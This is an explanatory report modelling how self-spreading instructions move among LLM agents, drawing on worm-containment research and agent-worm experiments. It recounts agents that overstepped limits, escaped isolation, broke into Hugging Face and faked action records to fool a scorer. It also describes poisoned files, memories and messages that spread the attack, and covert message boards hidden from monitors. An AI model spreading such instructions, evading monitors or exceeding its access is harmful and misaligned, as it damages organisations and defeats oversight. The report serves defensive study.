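A fast worm leaves little time for quarantine, but it still has to probe many addresses to find a vulnerable machine. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proposed limiting each machine to M probes. If a probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability p, then R, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects, is Mp. The worm is certain to die out if R is at most 1, that is, if M is at most 1/p, which is 11,930 for Code-Red.

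This is the 19.9-minute threshold expressed in probes, since a machine that sends 10 a second sends 11,930 in that time. The time limit depends on the worm's speed. It is 33 minutes at 6 probes a second, the rate that Sellke and colleagues take from measurements of the real Code-Red, and it would be 3 seconds at Slammer's 4,000 a second. The limit on probes stays at 11,930, and it also works against a worm that probes slowly, or stops for days at a time, to avoid attention.

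One system counts how many different addresses each machine contacts over a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches a set limit goes offline until somebody has checked it for infection, so the limit works even if nobody has recognised the worm. Administrators also check the other machines at the end of each period before resetting the counters, because an undetected worm would otherwise get a new allowance.

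With a limit of 10,000, R is 0.84. Sellke and colleagues calculated that an outbreak starting with ten infected machines would have a 95% chance of staying under 150 machines and a 99% chance of staying under 360. Their formula closely matched 1,000 simulated outbreaks. A limit of 5,000 would keep 95% of outbreaks to about 27 machines or fewer.

Such limits would hardly affect normal work. The researchers examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, during a period with no known worm. About 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A monthly limit of 5,000 addresses would have caused no false alarms. Zou's dynamic quarantine, by contrast, needed an alarm for each suspicious machine and could only slow the worm down.

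*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes a method that stops infected machines much sooner by looking for failed connections. Most random probes reach no working machine, so a worm produces many failures in a short time. The method can stop an infected machine after fewer than ten probes. If one address in 256 belongs to a vulnerable machine, ten probes infect an average of 0.04 other machines.

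A worm can evade this kind of detector by probing slowly. Weaver and colleagues consider a company with 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses and a worm that sends half of its probes to addresses inside the company. If the detector ignores anything slower than one probe a second, the worm can double about every 8.5 minutes without setting it off. If the detector responds to anything faster than one probe a minute, the worm can double only about every 8.5 hours, which gives people time to notice. Weaver and colleagues stress that detectors must cover the whole company, because a single uncontrolled machine sending 10 probes a second could try every address in under two hours.

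Limits on contacts can also be combined with alerts. Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues (2004), in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, simulated 1,000 machines in 100 groups. Each group had a gateway that limited how many outside machines its members could contact, and the gateways shared alerts about suspicious activity. The combination slowed or suppressed infections better than either measure did alone. Alerts take time to gather, and a fast worm can spread before they do unless something else slows it down. The limits are weaker against a slow worm, which may never contact enough machines to trigger them.

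### Agents with few contacts and changing instructions

An infected assistant can write its instruction into a report that colleagues' assistants would have opened anyway, so it does not need to search through billions of addresses. Weaver and colleagues describe containing worms that find their targets without scanning as an open research problem. Porras and colleagues note that connection limits work better against random scanning than against worms that use existing links between machines.

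If half of the agents that read an infected file become infected, p is 0.5, and each agent's files could reach at most two other agents before somebody checked the agent. An office assistant could do very little under that limit. Sellke's limit is practical for random-scanning worms because such a worm needs nearly 12,000 contacts to infect one machine, while most clean machines make fewer than 100 in a month. An infected assistant, by contrast, may have exactly the same contacts as a clean one. A limit could still catch an unusual case, such as a new file that hundreds of agents open within minutes.

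Having few contacts helps defenders a little, because an infection soon runs out of clean agents to reach. In the earlier example with five contacts per agent, this raised the threshold from 5 hours to 7.2. But the hand calculation for Code-Red doesn't work for agents, because it used an infection rate derived from the probe rate, the number of vulnerable machines and the number of addresses, all of which were known. For agents, someone has to measure how often others read an infected agent's files and how often reading one leads to infection.

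Content filtering carries over to agents more easily if the instruction stays the same as it spreads. In *AgentWorm* (2026), copies carried in files stay almost identical however often they spread, so one description might be enough to recognise them all. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the wording can change in the version of the attack that needs no outside server, as long as the attacker's goal and enough of the instructions for spreading survive.

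Most attacks on agents would probably fall somewhere between an instruction that never changes and one that is different in every copy. Suppose that a share q of new infections keeps the exact wording and that every change creates a version no existing filter can recognise. The administrators identify each version a time T after its first infection, then immediately isolate every agent that holds it. Agents with the same wording then play the part of the recorded chains in the contact-tracing example, and the outbreak dies out if T is below

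−ln(1 − q)/(qb)

With b at 0.2 per hour, the limit is 5 hours if every copy is different, 10 hours if 80% keep the wording and 23 hours if 99% do. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, about four fifths of the files containing the instruction had it word for word, which would put the limit near 10 hours in this example. A filter that recognised the meaning of an instruction would treat many reworded copies as the same version, which would raise q and give the administrators more time.

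## How fast infections spread in experiments with language-model agents

Researchers measure the infection rate among AI agents by letting an instruction spread and counting the infections. Wu and colleagues describe an early example, *Agent Smith* (2024), which planted a harmful image in one simulated agent's memory and found that it spread as agents interacted in pairs. More recent experiments use agents that handle files, memories and messages, and some measure the quantities needed for timing calculations, such as R, the generation interval and the latent period.

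### Private assistants linked by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* has the most complete measurements. Its main experiments used 36 simulated settings, half of them workplaces and half from private life, such as running a home or planning a party. Each setting had 3 to 12 people, with one assistant per person, and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. Each run started with one poisoned file. At each step, some of the people asked their assistants to read, write or edit a file. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four language models, and all the assistants in a run used the same model.

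Three larger settings each had 30 assistants, about 190 tasks and up to 60 time steps. They began with three poisoned files, held by three different assistants. Each model ran once in each setting, for a total of 12 runs.

| Model | Agents infected, small settings | Readers of an infected file who adopt the goal | Agents infected, large settings | Early R, large settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
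| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

These percentages count agents that stored the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, 32% to 73% of agents in the small settings also stored enough of the instruction to pass it on.

Runs in the small settings often ran out of time or uninfected agents before the infection died out. In 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection had either reached every agent or lengthened its chain in the last three time steps. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that a chain of infections had a 98% chance of reaching one more agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a 71% chance with GPT-5.6 Luna.

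An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal, but only 18% to 55% of clean assistants' reads, depending on the model, were of infected files. The infection rate b therefore depends heavily on how often infected files are shared, which administrators can influence. The rate is also hard to predict for a particular office. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of agents infected ranged from none to all, even among equally busy settings. Neither the number of people nor the density of their sharing links explained the difference.

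The early R in the table covers only the agents infected by step 15, of which there were just 19 to 30 per model. The value for Kimi-K2.6 is high largely because one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, the value would be about 1.4.

R0 was probably higher than these values. By step 15, 103 of the 360 agents in the 12 runs were infected, so the early agents did much of their infecting when fewer clean agents were left. The outbreaks eventually reached 318 agents. Adjusted for the three agents infected at the start of each run, the final-size equation gives an R0 of about 2.3. This figure is rough because the equation assumes random mixing, while the agents shared files within social circles. For agents infected between steps 16 and 30, R had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.9.

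The 30 assistants handled about 190 tasks over 60 time steps, so each acted about once every 9.5 steps. The median generation interval was 10 steps (7 to 16 for the middle half), about as long as an assistant waited between tasks. This comparison applies to a real office better than the number of steps does.

The number of infected agents grew almost linearly, by about one every two steps, although an R above 1 would normally make an outbreak accelerate. The researchers attribute this to the limited exchange of files and the shrinking supply of clean agents. The schedule probably contributed too, because nearly every infected assistant stored the goal on or soon after its first task, and the correlation between the two times was 0.96. The curve therefore largely reflects when each assistant got its first task. In an office where every assistant is already at work, an outbreak could grow faster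 at first.

All these results come from an attack that used an outside server to keep its copies from degrading. The researchers also tested a version without the server, on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. Infected assistants left the instruction out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first link of a chain and about 65% at the next two. But the researchers spent much less effort improving this version, so they treat its results as a lower bound.

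### The agents and files that spread most

In the 12 large runs, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Some of this unevenness would occur by chance. The average infected agent infected about 0.9 others, so if infections had been distributed at random, about 41% of infected agents would have infected nobody and the top 20% would have caused about 53% of transmissions. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna came close to this pattern. None of them infected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions. Among agents running the other models, the three most prolific infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

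Agents infected late in a run had little time to infect others. Even among agents infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

Uneven spread makes quarantine less predictable. An administrator who isolates infected agents in the order they are detected will often remove one that would have infected no others, while one that goes on to infect 19 stays in service.

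But an administrator could identify the most dangerous agents from file records before any outbreak. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose files the most other agents read in its run. In the earlier example of a network with hubs, records like these would show which agents need the faster response. Two of the three also had a head start because they were infected within the first five steps, so readership does not fully explain how much they spread the infection. Well-connected agents were about as likely to be infected as others. Among agents with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the rest became infected.

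Infected files are a harder problem. In a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps, and those agents led to eight more infections. The file thus accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. An agent wrote it at step 5, and isolating that agent at step 6 would have prevented none of the 22.

In another run with the same model, there was at first no infected agent to isolate. An assistant read one of the original poisoned files but did not adopt the goal, so a monitor that checked only that assistant's memory would have found nothing wrong. But the file stayed in use and infected three other assistants. Those three and the agents infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

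Such long-lived files are unusual, but they matter because so many agents read them. However quickly somebody isolated the author of the 41-step file, the effectiveness of isolation (e in the missed-cases formula) would have been very low. Administrators would also have had to withdraw the file.

### Latent periods and scheduled turns

In the file-sharing settings, the latent period lasted until a user requested a document. It probably made up most of the ten-step generation interval, because an infected file typically reached its next victim in about three steps.

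The wait can be much longer if the assistant retrieves only memories that seem relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested single assistants, with no spread between them. In their main tests, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve for each new conversation. It retrieved the poisoned memory in 90% to 98% of conversations on a related subject and in 3% to 18% of the others.

Suppose one conversation in ten is on a related subject, and the retrieval rates are 95% for those and 5% for the rest. An infected agent would then first retrieve the memory after seven conversations on average, but about 5% of infected agents would still not have retrieved it after 20. Agents that retrieved the memory during a related task involving tools pursued the attacker's aim in only 60% to 89% of tests. Agents infected by the same file on the same morning could therefore become infectious days apart. Other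 assistants load every stored memory into every conversation, which removes the wait for retrieval.

Some agents can act without waiting for a user, because they wake at regular intervals to look for unfinished work. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent and gives it memory and tools. An infected agent kept the instruction until its next scheduled turn, then sent it to others through a shared chat channel. The infection reached three agents in a row, both within each framework and in a chain that crossed from one framework to another, without anyone having to act after the first message.

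Zha and Wang conclude that the speed of spread depends mainly on the time between scheduled turns, and that with short intervals an infection could reach every connected agent within minutes. They report the length of the chains but no times, so this is an inference from the design, though a reasonable one. If agents wake every 30 minutes, each at its own time, a newly infected agent waits 15 minutes on average, and at most 30, for its next turn. The third agent in a chain becomes infected after two such waits, about half an hour after the first. One message can reach everybody in a channel, so the number infected in each generation depends on how many agents are listening.

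Administrators usually choose this interval, so they could lengthen the latent period by waking agents less often. They could also check an agent's stored tasks just before each turn. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging in one framework, the agent kept the instruction but could not pass it on, so it was isolated but still infected.

In a busy chat, the latent period can be very short. *AgentWorm* reports one example in which an agent stored the instruction at 14:33:15 and sent it to a newcomer 90 seconds later. For 55 of those seconds, the agent was waiting for the newcomer's greeting. One example does not give a typical latent period, but it shows that a response that takes minutes could be too late for some agents.

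### From success rates to a projected epidemic

The main trials in *AgentWorm* used unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, which could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. The trials covered three routes of infection (a web page, a shared add-on and a direct message), three harmful actions and five language models, with 50 trials of each combination and 2,250 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instruction, carried out the harmful action after a restart and then passed the instruction on during a routine exchange. The success rate was 63% overall, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

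The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages, where repeated rewording weakened the instruction. Because the experiment stopped at five hops, it is unknown how much longer the add-on and web-page chains would have become. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still held the instruction after five restarts.

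Everything else *AgentWorm* reports about the size of an outbreak is a projection. The projection assumes 40,000 agents that mix at random, each with five contacts per "interaction cycle". It uses the success rate in the trials as the chance that a contact leads to infection. In every cycle, operators clean a fixed share of the infected agents, which can then be reinfected.

If k is the number of contacts and s the success rate, each infected agent infects ks others per cycle while nearly all agents are clean. One infected agent has then become 1 + ks by the end of the cycle, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln(1 + ks). If operators clean a share g of infected agents per cycle, a share 1 − g remains, so the cleaning rate is −ln(1 − g). The infection persists if growth outpaces cleaning, that is, if this ratio is above 1:

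ln(1 + ks) / −ln(1 − g)

The ratio is equivalent to R in the earlier model of agents that return to service, so the infected share settles at 1 − 1/ratio. The table shows this share for the least and most susceptible models and for the average of all five.

| | Kimi-K2.5 | All five models | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in trials | 40% | 63% | 84% |
| New infections per agent per cycle | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
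| Ratio with 5% cleaned per cycle | 21 | 28 | 32 |
| Infected at any time | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Ratio with 50% cleaned per cycle | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Infected at any time | 37% | 51% | 58% |
| Cleaning per cycle needed to end the outbreak | 67% | 76% | 81% |

Cleaning half of all infected agents every cycle still leaves between 37% and 58% of agents infected, because each infected agent passes on the instruction several times per cycle and cleaned agents are soon reinfected.

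In *AgentWorm*'s formula, the ratio falls below 1 once g exceeds ks/(1 + ks), so the outbreak would die out if operators cleaned more than 67% to 81% of infected agents per cycle. The formula therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself. Cleaning that many agents may be difficult in practice, but the projection gives no reason to think it impossible. The length of a cycle is not given, so 81% per cycle might mean acting within minutes or within days.

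The paper also uses the symbol R0 for ks, which is easy to misread. R0 should count all the infections an agent causes, whereas ks counts only those in one cycle. An outbreak is therefore possible even when ks looks too low for one. With a single contact per cycle and the average success rate, for example, ks would be 0.63. But if operators cleaned only 5% of agents per cycle, the average agent would stay infected for many cycles, the ratio would be 9.5, and about 90% of agents would be infected at any time.

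The projection is sensitive to what counts as a successful contact. For Kimi-K2.5, the 40% success rate allows up to three attempts to infect each agent, and the first attempt succeeded only 22% of the time. If a cycle allows one attempt per contact, the infected share with half of agents cleaned falls from 37% to about 7%. But the 40% rate also excludes agents that passed the instruction on without carrying out the harmful action. Counting every agent that passed it on gives a rate of 55%, which raises the infected share from 37% to about 48%. The number of contacts, which the researchers assumed and did not measure, matters just as much.

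Agents that spread the instruction without carrying out the harmful action are also harder to notice. In tests, a setting that restricts which commands an agent can run stopped every harmful action, but 70% of agents still passed on the instruction, compared with 76% without the restriction. A company that relies on this setting might prevent the damage but also remove the symptom most likely to raise an alarm. A different setting, which discarded the agent's file changes at the end of each session, stopped the infection completely because the instruction never reached permanent storage.

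### Adoption after exposure

An agent's good record on ordinary tasks is poor evidence that it will resist infection. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent took over unfinished work from another agent that was about to do something prohibited. They tested four model configurations that could take over a pending action directly. These configurations took the prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, in 10% to 90% of cases when the user openly asked for it, and in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited the unfinished work.

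In the simplest form of their epidemic model, R is the number of times an infected agent hands over its work before it recovers or is isolated, multiplied by the share of recipients that adopt the unsafe plan. R reaches 1 at 2.5 handovers if 40% of recipients adopt the plan, and at about 1.05 if 95% do. Isolation would have to come very early to keep R below 1.

The experiment does not show that such an outbreak would happen, and Wu and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining one. It covered a single handover and recorded whether the recipient took the prohibited action, but did not test whether the recipient would involve a third agent. The unsafe work also came from a model modified to produce it. Each scenario ran once under each condition, so even a configuration with no harm in 20 normal tasks could have a true harm rate of up to about 14%.

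Two of the configurations caused harm in at most 20% of cases when they were handed only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the unsafe work, compared with 40% and 85% when they were handed all of it. The harmful cases with partial work all occurred when the shortened version still contained a complete command. Stopping an agent while it is still planning may therefore prevent most of the transmission, although these tests were exploratory and one configuration mostly did nothing useful with a partial plan.

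Wu and colleagues also checked whether agents that were meant to work separately could reach one another. In one public evaluation system, two agents ran in separate containers, which are closed-off environments for running programs. The containers shared a network by default, and the researchers passed test messages from one to the other. Disabling the receiving container's network closed this path. Administrators who cut only the connections they know about could leave an infected agent in contact with the rest.

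Warning the other agents is another possible response to the first alarm. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideas that spread through teams of AI agents when one agent persuades others in ordinary messages. The agents also saved these goals and ideas in files, so clearing an agent's working context did not remove them. But they did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. If that holds more generally, a warning could reduce b within minutes, long before administrators find every infected agent.

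Other experiments suggest that a warning would often be less effective. *AgentWorm* tested three sets of written safety rules, and the most specific one reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. An infected agent that contacts five others per cycle would still infect nearly two of them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that one optimised set of rules lowered the share of poisoned memories that Kimi-K2.6 stored from 95% to 6%, but the share rose to 65% when they let the attack adapt to the rules. A new warning might slow an outbreak already under way, because an attack with fixed instructions cannot adapt to it, but attackers can prepare for a warning they know about.

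### Outbreaks that nobody tried to stop

None of these studies varied the isolation delay in an experiment. *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept infected assistants in service until the end of each run. It argues that resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, but did not test this. *AgentWorm* varied the speed of cleaning only in its projection, and Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the time to detection and containment but did not measure it themselves. Any threshold delay for agents based on this work is therefore calculated from the measured rates of spread.

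Those rates depend partly on how the researchers designed the tests. In the large file-sharing settings, they placed 65% to 80% of the agents within three exchanges of a poisoned file and gave every agent between two and six independent routes of exposure, so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor infect everybody too easily. Because of this design, the absence of failed outbreaks in the 12 runs is weak evidence of how often an infection would die out in a real company.

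Several features of the tests probably made the spread faster than it would be in practice. The simulated users followed a fixed list of requests and never remarked on strange text in a report. All the assistants in a file-sharing run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model, so a mixed group might be more resistant. The researchers did not test the strongest models available, and they abandoned an attempt on Grok 4.6 because of the cost, after the attack had reached a second assistant in only about 20% of recent runs. *AgentWorm* used a channel with no human observers or unrelated messages, and its researchers expect slower spread in real channels.

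Other features of the experiments could have slowed the spread. An assistant in the large settings had only six or seven tasks in an entire run, and no time step had more than eight tasks. A real assistant may handle six or seven tasks in a morning, and a file in a company-wide folder can have far more than 30 readers.

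## How long intrusions and unauthorized agent activity go unnoticed in practice

None of the experiments with language-model agents measured how long an infection would go unnoticed in a working organization. Security companies' statistics on how long human intruders stay hidden give some idea, as do several incidents that came to light in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorization.

### Dwell times in 2025

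Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for other organisations, publishes dwell times every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software.

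Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, twice the share of the year before. The rise does not mean that defenders became slower, and organisations first detected 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before.

An outside party told the organisation about the intrusion in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, because they cannot collect a ransom without making contact. Some dwell times are therefore short only because the attacker had finished. An instruction can spread between agents without anyone alerting the victim, so espionage cases may be a better guide to how long it could stay hidden.

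Attackers also hand access to one another much faster than defenders detect them. In some intrusions, one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which then steals data or demands a ransom. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. Damage may come later, since the second group can wait before using the tools. But a security team that leaves a minor alert until the next morning will usually be too late to prevent the hand-off, and Mandiant recommends treating such alerts as urgent.

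### What dwell times leave out

Dwell time is measured for a whole organisation, so it cannot be used as the detection lag of each infected agent. Suppose one infected agent is as hard to notice as a typical intruder, with a constant hourly chance of discovery and a median time to discovery of 14 days. If each infected agent infects 0.2 others per hour in a large network, the earlier formula gives an average of 98 infected agents at the first alarm, which comes after about 23 hours. If the infection is as hard to notice as espionage, with a median of 122 days, the averages are about 850 agents and 34 hours. The organisation would report a dwell time of a day or so in both cases, although a single infected agent could have stayed hidden for weeks or months.

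The statistics include only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. Omitting undiscovered intrusions lowers the median, while omitting those that a company found and removed by itself within an hour raises it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

When the number of intrusions is growing, short dwell times are also overrepresented among the intrusions discovered each year. Suppose half of all new intrusions last 10 days and half last 400, and the number of new intrusions doubles every year. The 400-day intrusions discovered this year began when new intrusions were less than half as frequent as they are now, so they make up only about a third of this year's discoveries. Early statistics on infected agents would have the same bias if agent use were growing quickly.

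The median also hides the longest cases. If nine intrusions last 14 days and a tenth lasts 393, the mean is 52 days.

The date an intrusion began can be uncertain. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard time for keeping logs, so an organisation that discovers an intruder after 393 days has usually lost the logs of the first 303. Some attackers also delete logs. An investigator who dates the break-in from the oldest surviving trace will report too short a dwell time, and could make the same error with an agent whose memory entries carry no dates.

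The intruder may also remain after the dwell time ends. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. Removing it could take much longer than the response times assumed for agents so far.

Mandiant sells investigations, and its parent company sells security products, so both benefit if customers believe intruders are hard to find. The figures also describe mostly human attackers. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and says most still resulted from human and systemic failures.

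### Early alarms at OpenAI

The best-documented case of unauthorized agent activity began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but all of them could reach Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and some used it to leave messages for one another.

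OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the first such message to 12 May, during an earlier training run. Several people noticed parts of what followed, as the table shows. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What people noticed | How long it had been going on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | About two weeks for the messages | Nothing that ended the activity |
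| 27 June | A scan of OpenAI's internal network | Unknown, but agents had taken control of Artifactory the day before | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in to Artifactory | Nine days | Took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| By 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Up to two and a half days | Cut off the agents' network access |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | 11.5 days since the agents had regained internet access | Began stopping the agents after five and a half hours |

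The monitoring tool raised the 27 June alert fairly quickly, and investigators connected the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. But the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A faster monitor would have made little difference that day, because they had found the right agents but misjudged how serious the activity was.

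The alarm on 5 July came only because the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. The Slammer worm was noticed in a similar way, because it overloaded networks. This time the responders found the break-in, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also deleted the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why its messages mattered, although an internal team had seen some of the messages in May.

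The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. Agents had internet access again by 00:06 on 8 July and a new message board by 16:01, less than three days after the rebuild. The responders had cleaned the place where agents left messages but had not changed the agents themselves. The model behind most of the later activity had been trained while the old board was available, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

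These dates make it difficult to separate detection lag from response time. Sixty-eight days passed between the first message on 12 May and the first attempt to stop the agents on 19 July. If the alert of 27 June counts as recognition, the detection lag was 46 days and the response time 22 days. If only the alert of 19 July counts, the detection lag was 68 days and the response took a few hours. The 68-day total is measured on the network-wide clock, because the agents running in July were not the ones that had left messages in May.

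### A weekend at Hugging Face

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that over 50 agents joined the main new message board within a few hours of its first message (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

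OpenAI's report mentions no alarm on its side between 8 and 19 July. All 1,200 agents ran under the same monitoring, which apparently did not check for messages hidden in a package store, so they did not provide 1,200 separate chances of detection.

The number of participants is not an epidemic curve, because many of the newcomers came from further groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell on 12 July because many runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine, although nobody had isolated those agents.

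The length of the intrusion depends on which event counts as its start. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, including the time the agents spent reaching Hugging Face through other organisations' systems. By OpenAI's account, the first internal data leaked from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, 58 hours before the last recorded action, and the agents first ran a command there at 16:07, 46 hours before it. Hugging Face describes the intrusion as lasting roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, in a passage reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) places the last action after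 the security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face reacted quickly by the standards of human intrusions. Detection and response together took two and a half days, about a sixth of Mandiant's median dwell time. But the agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and they still had more than a day left after that.

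Most of the delay seems to have been detection lag. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, at least 43 of the 58 hours passed before anybody recognised the intrusion, and the team cut the agents off within about 14 hours of recognising it. A system that uses language models to sort security signals raised the alarm after connecting several of those signals.

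The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Agents that work without a user keep running at weekends, so their administrators need to respond as quickly then as on weekdays.

During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agents' actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The team then used an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An organisation without such a model ready could take longer to find out which systems were affected.

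### From disclosure to shutdown

Cutting off the intruders at Hugging Face did not stop them at OpenAI, because neither company knew where they came from. After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI thought it might be a victim and asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

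The alert that led responders to stop the agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 14:43 and gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59. At 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. The five-and-a-half-hour delay was short compared with the weeks before the alert, but by the end of it the agents had far more access than when the alert went off.

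Some of these agents used a different model from the one that had driven the attack on Hugging Face. They did not have to break into Artifactory from scratch, because earlier agents had stolen material from a signing key on 13 July and left it in a readable part of the store. The new agents found it and could use it to create their own administrator credentials. Like the report that infected Dev's assistant, these leftover files passed something harmful to new agents, in this case six days later and across two models. Stopping the first agents would not have been enough unless somebody had also removed the files.

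OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked for help revoking them, they learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers nine days after the first data leaked and four days after the attack became public.

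Isolation took longer still. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. If the versions had been infected agents, this last one would have been the missed case that keeps an outbreak going. OpenAI could decide centrally which models ran on its machines. This may be harder for an administrator whose users each have their own assistant.

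The evidence for these dates is uneven. Hugging Face's records support OpenAI's account of 9 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also worked at OpenAI for six days and received more than a thousand unedited transcripts, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or anything after 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the times of its internal alarms. It had some reason to present its response favourably, although it admits in its report that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

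### Monitoring after the incident

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out before acting, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the automatic scorer, but the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning.

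In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents made one command appear to be another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but a monitor that relied only on listed actions could have missed or misdated some events.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested the claim of a one-day warning. A known incident is also easier to catch than a new one, and OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its methods for reviewing old transcripts. Even if the claim is correct, an alert one day before the break-in could have come as late as the early morning of 10 July, when agents had been using the new board for about 36 hours. Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June.

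OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That would cut the response time to about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. These are targets, though, and they cover only the time after a monitor has flagged something. Pausing in cases of doubt will also stop some harmless work, as a more sensitive detector would.

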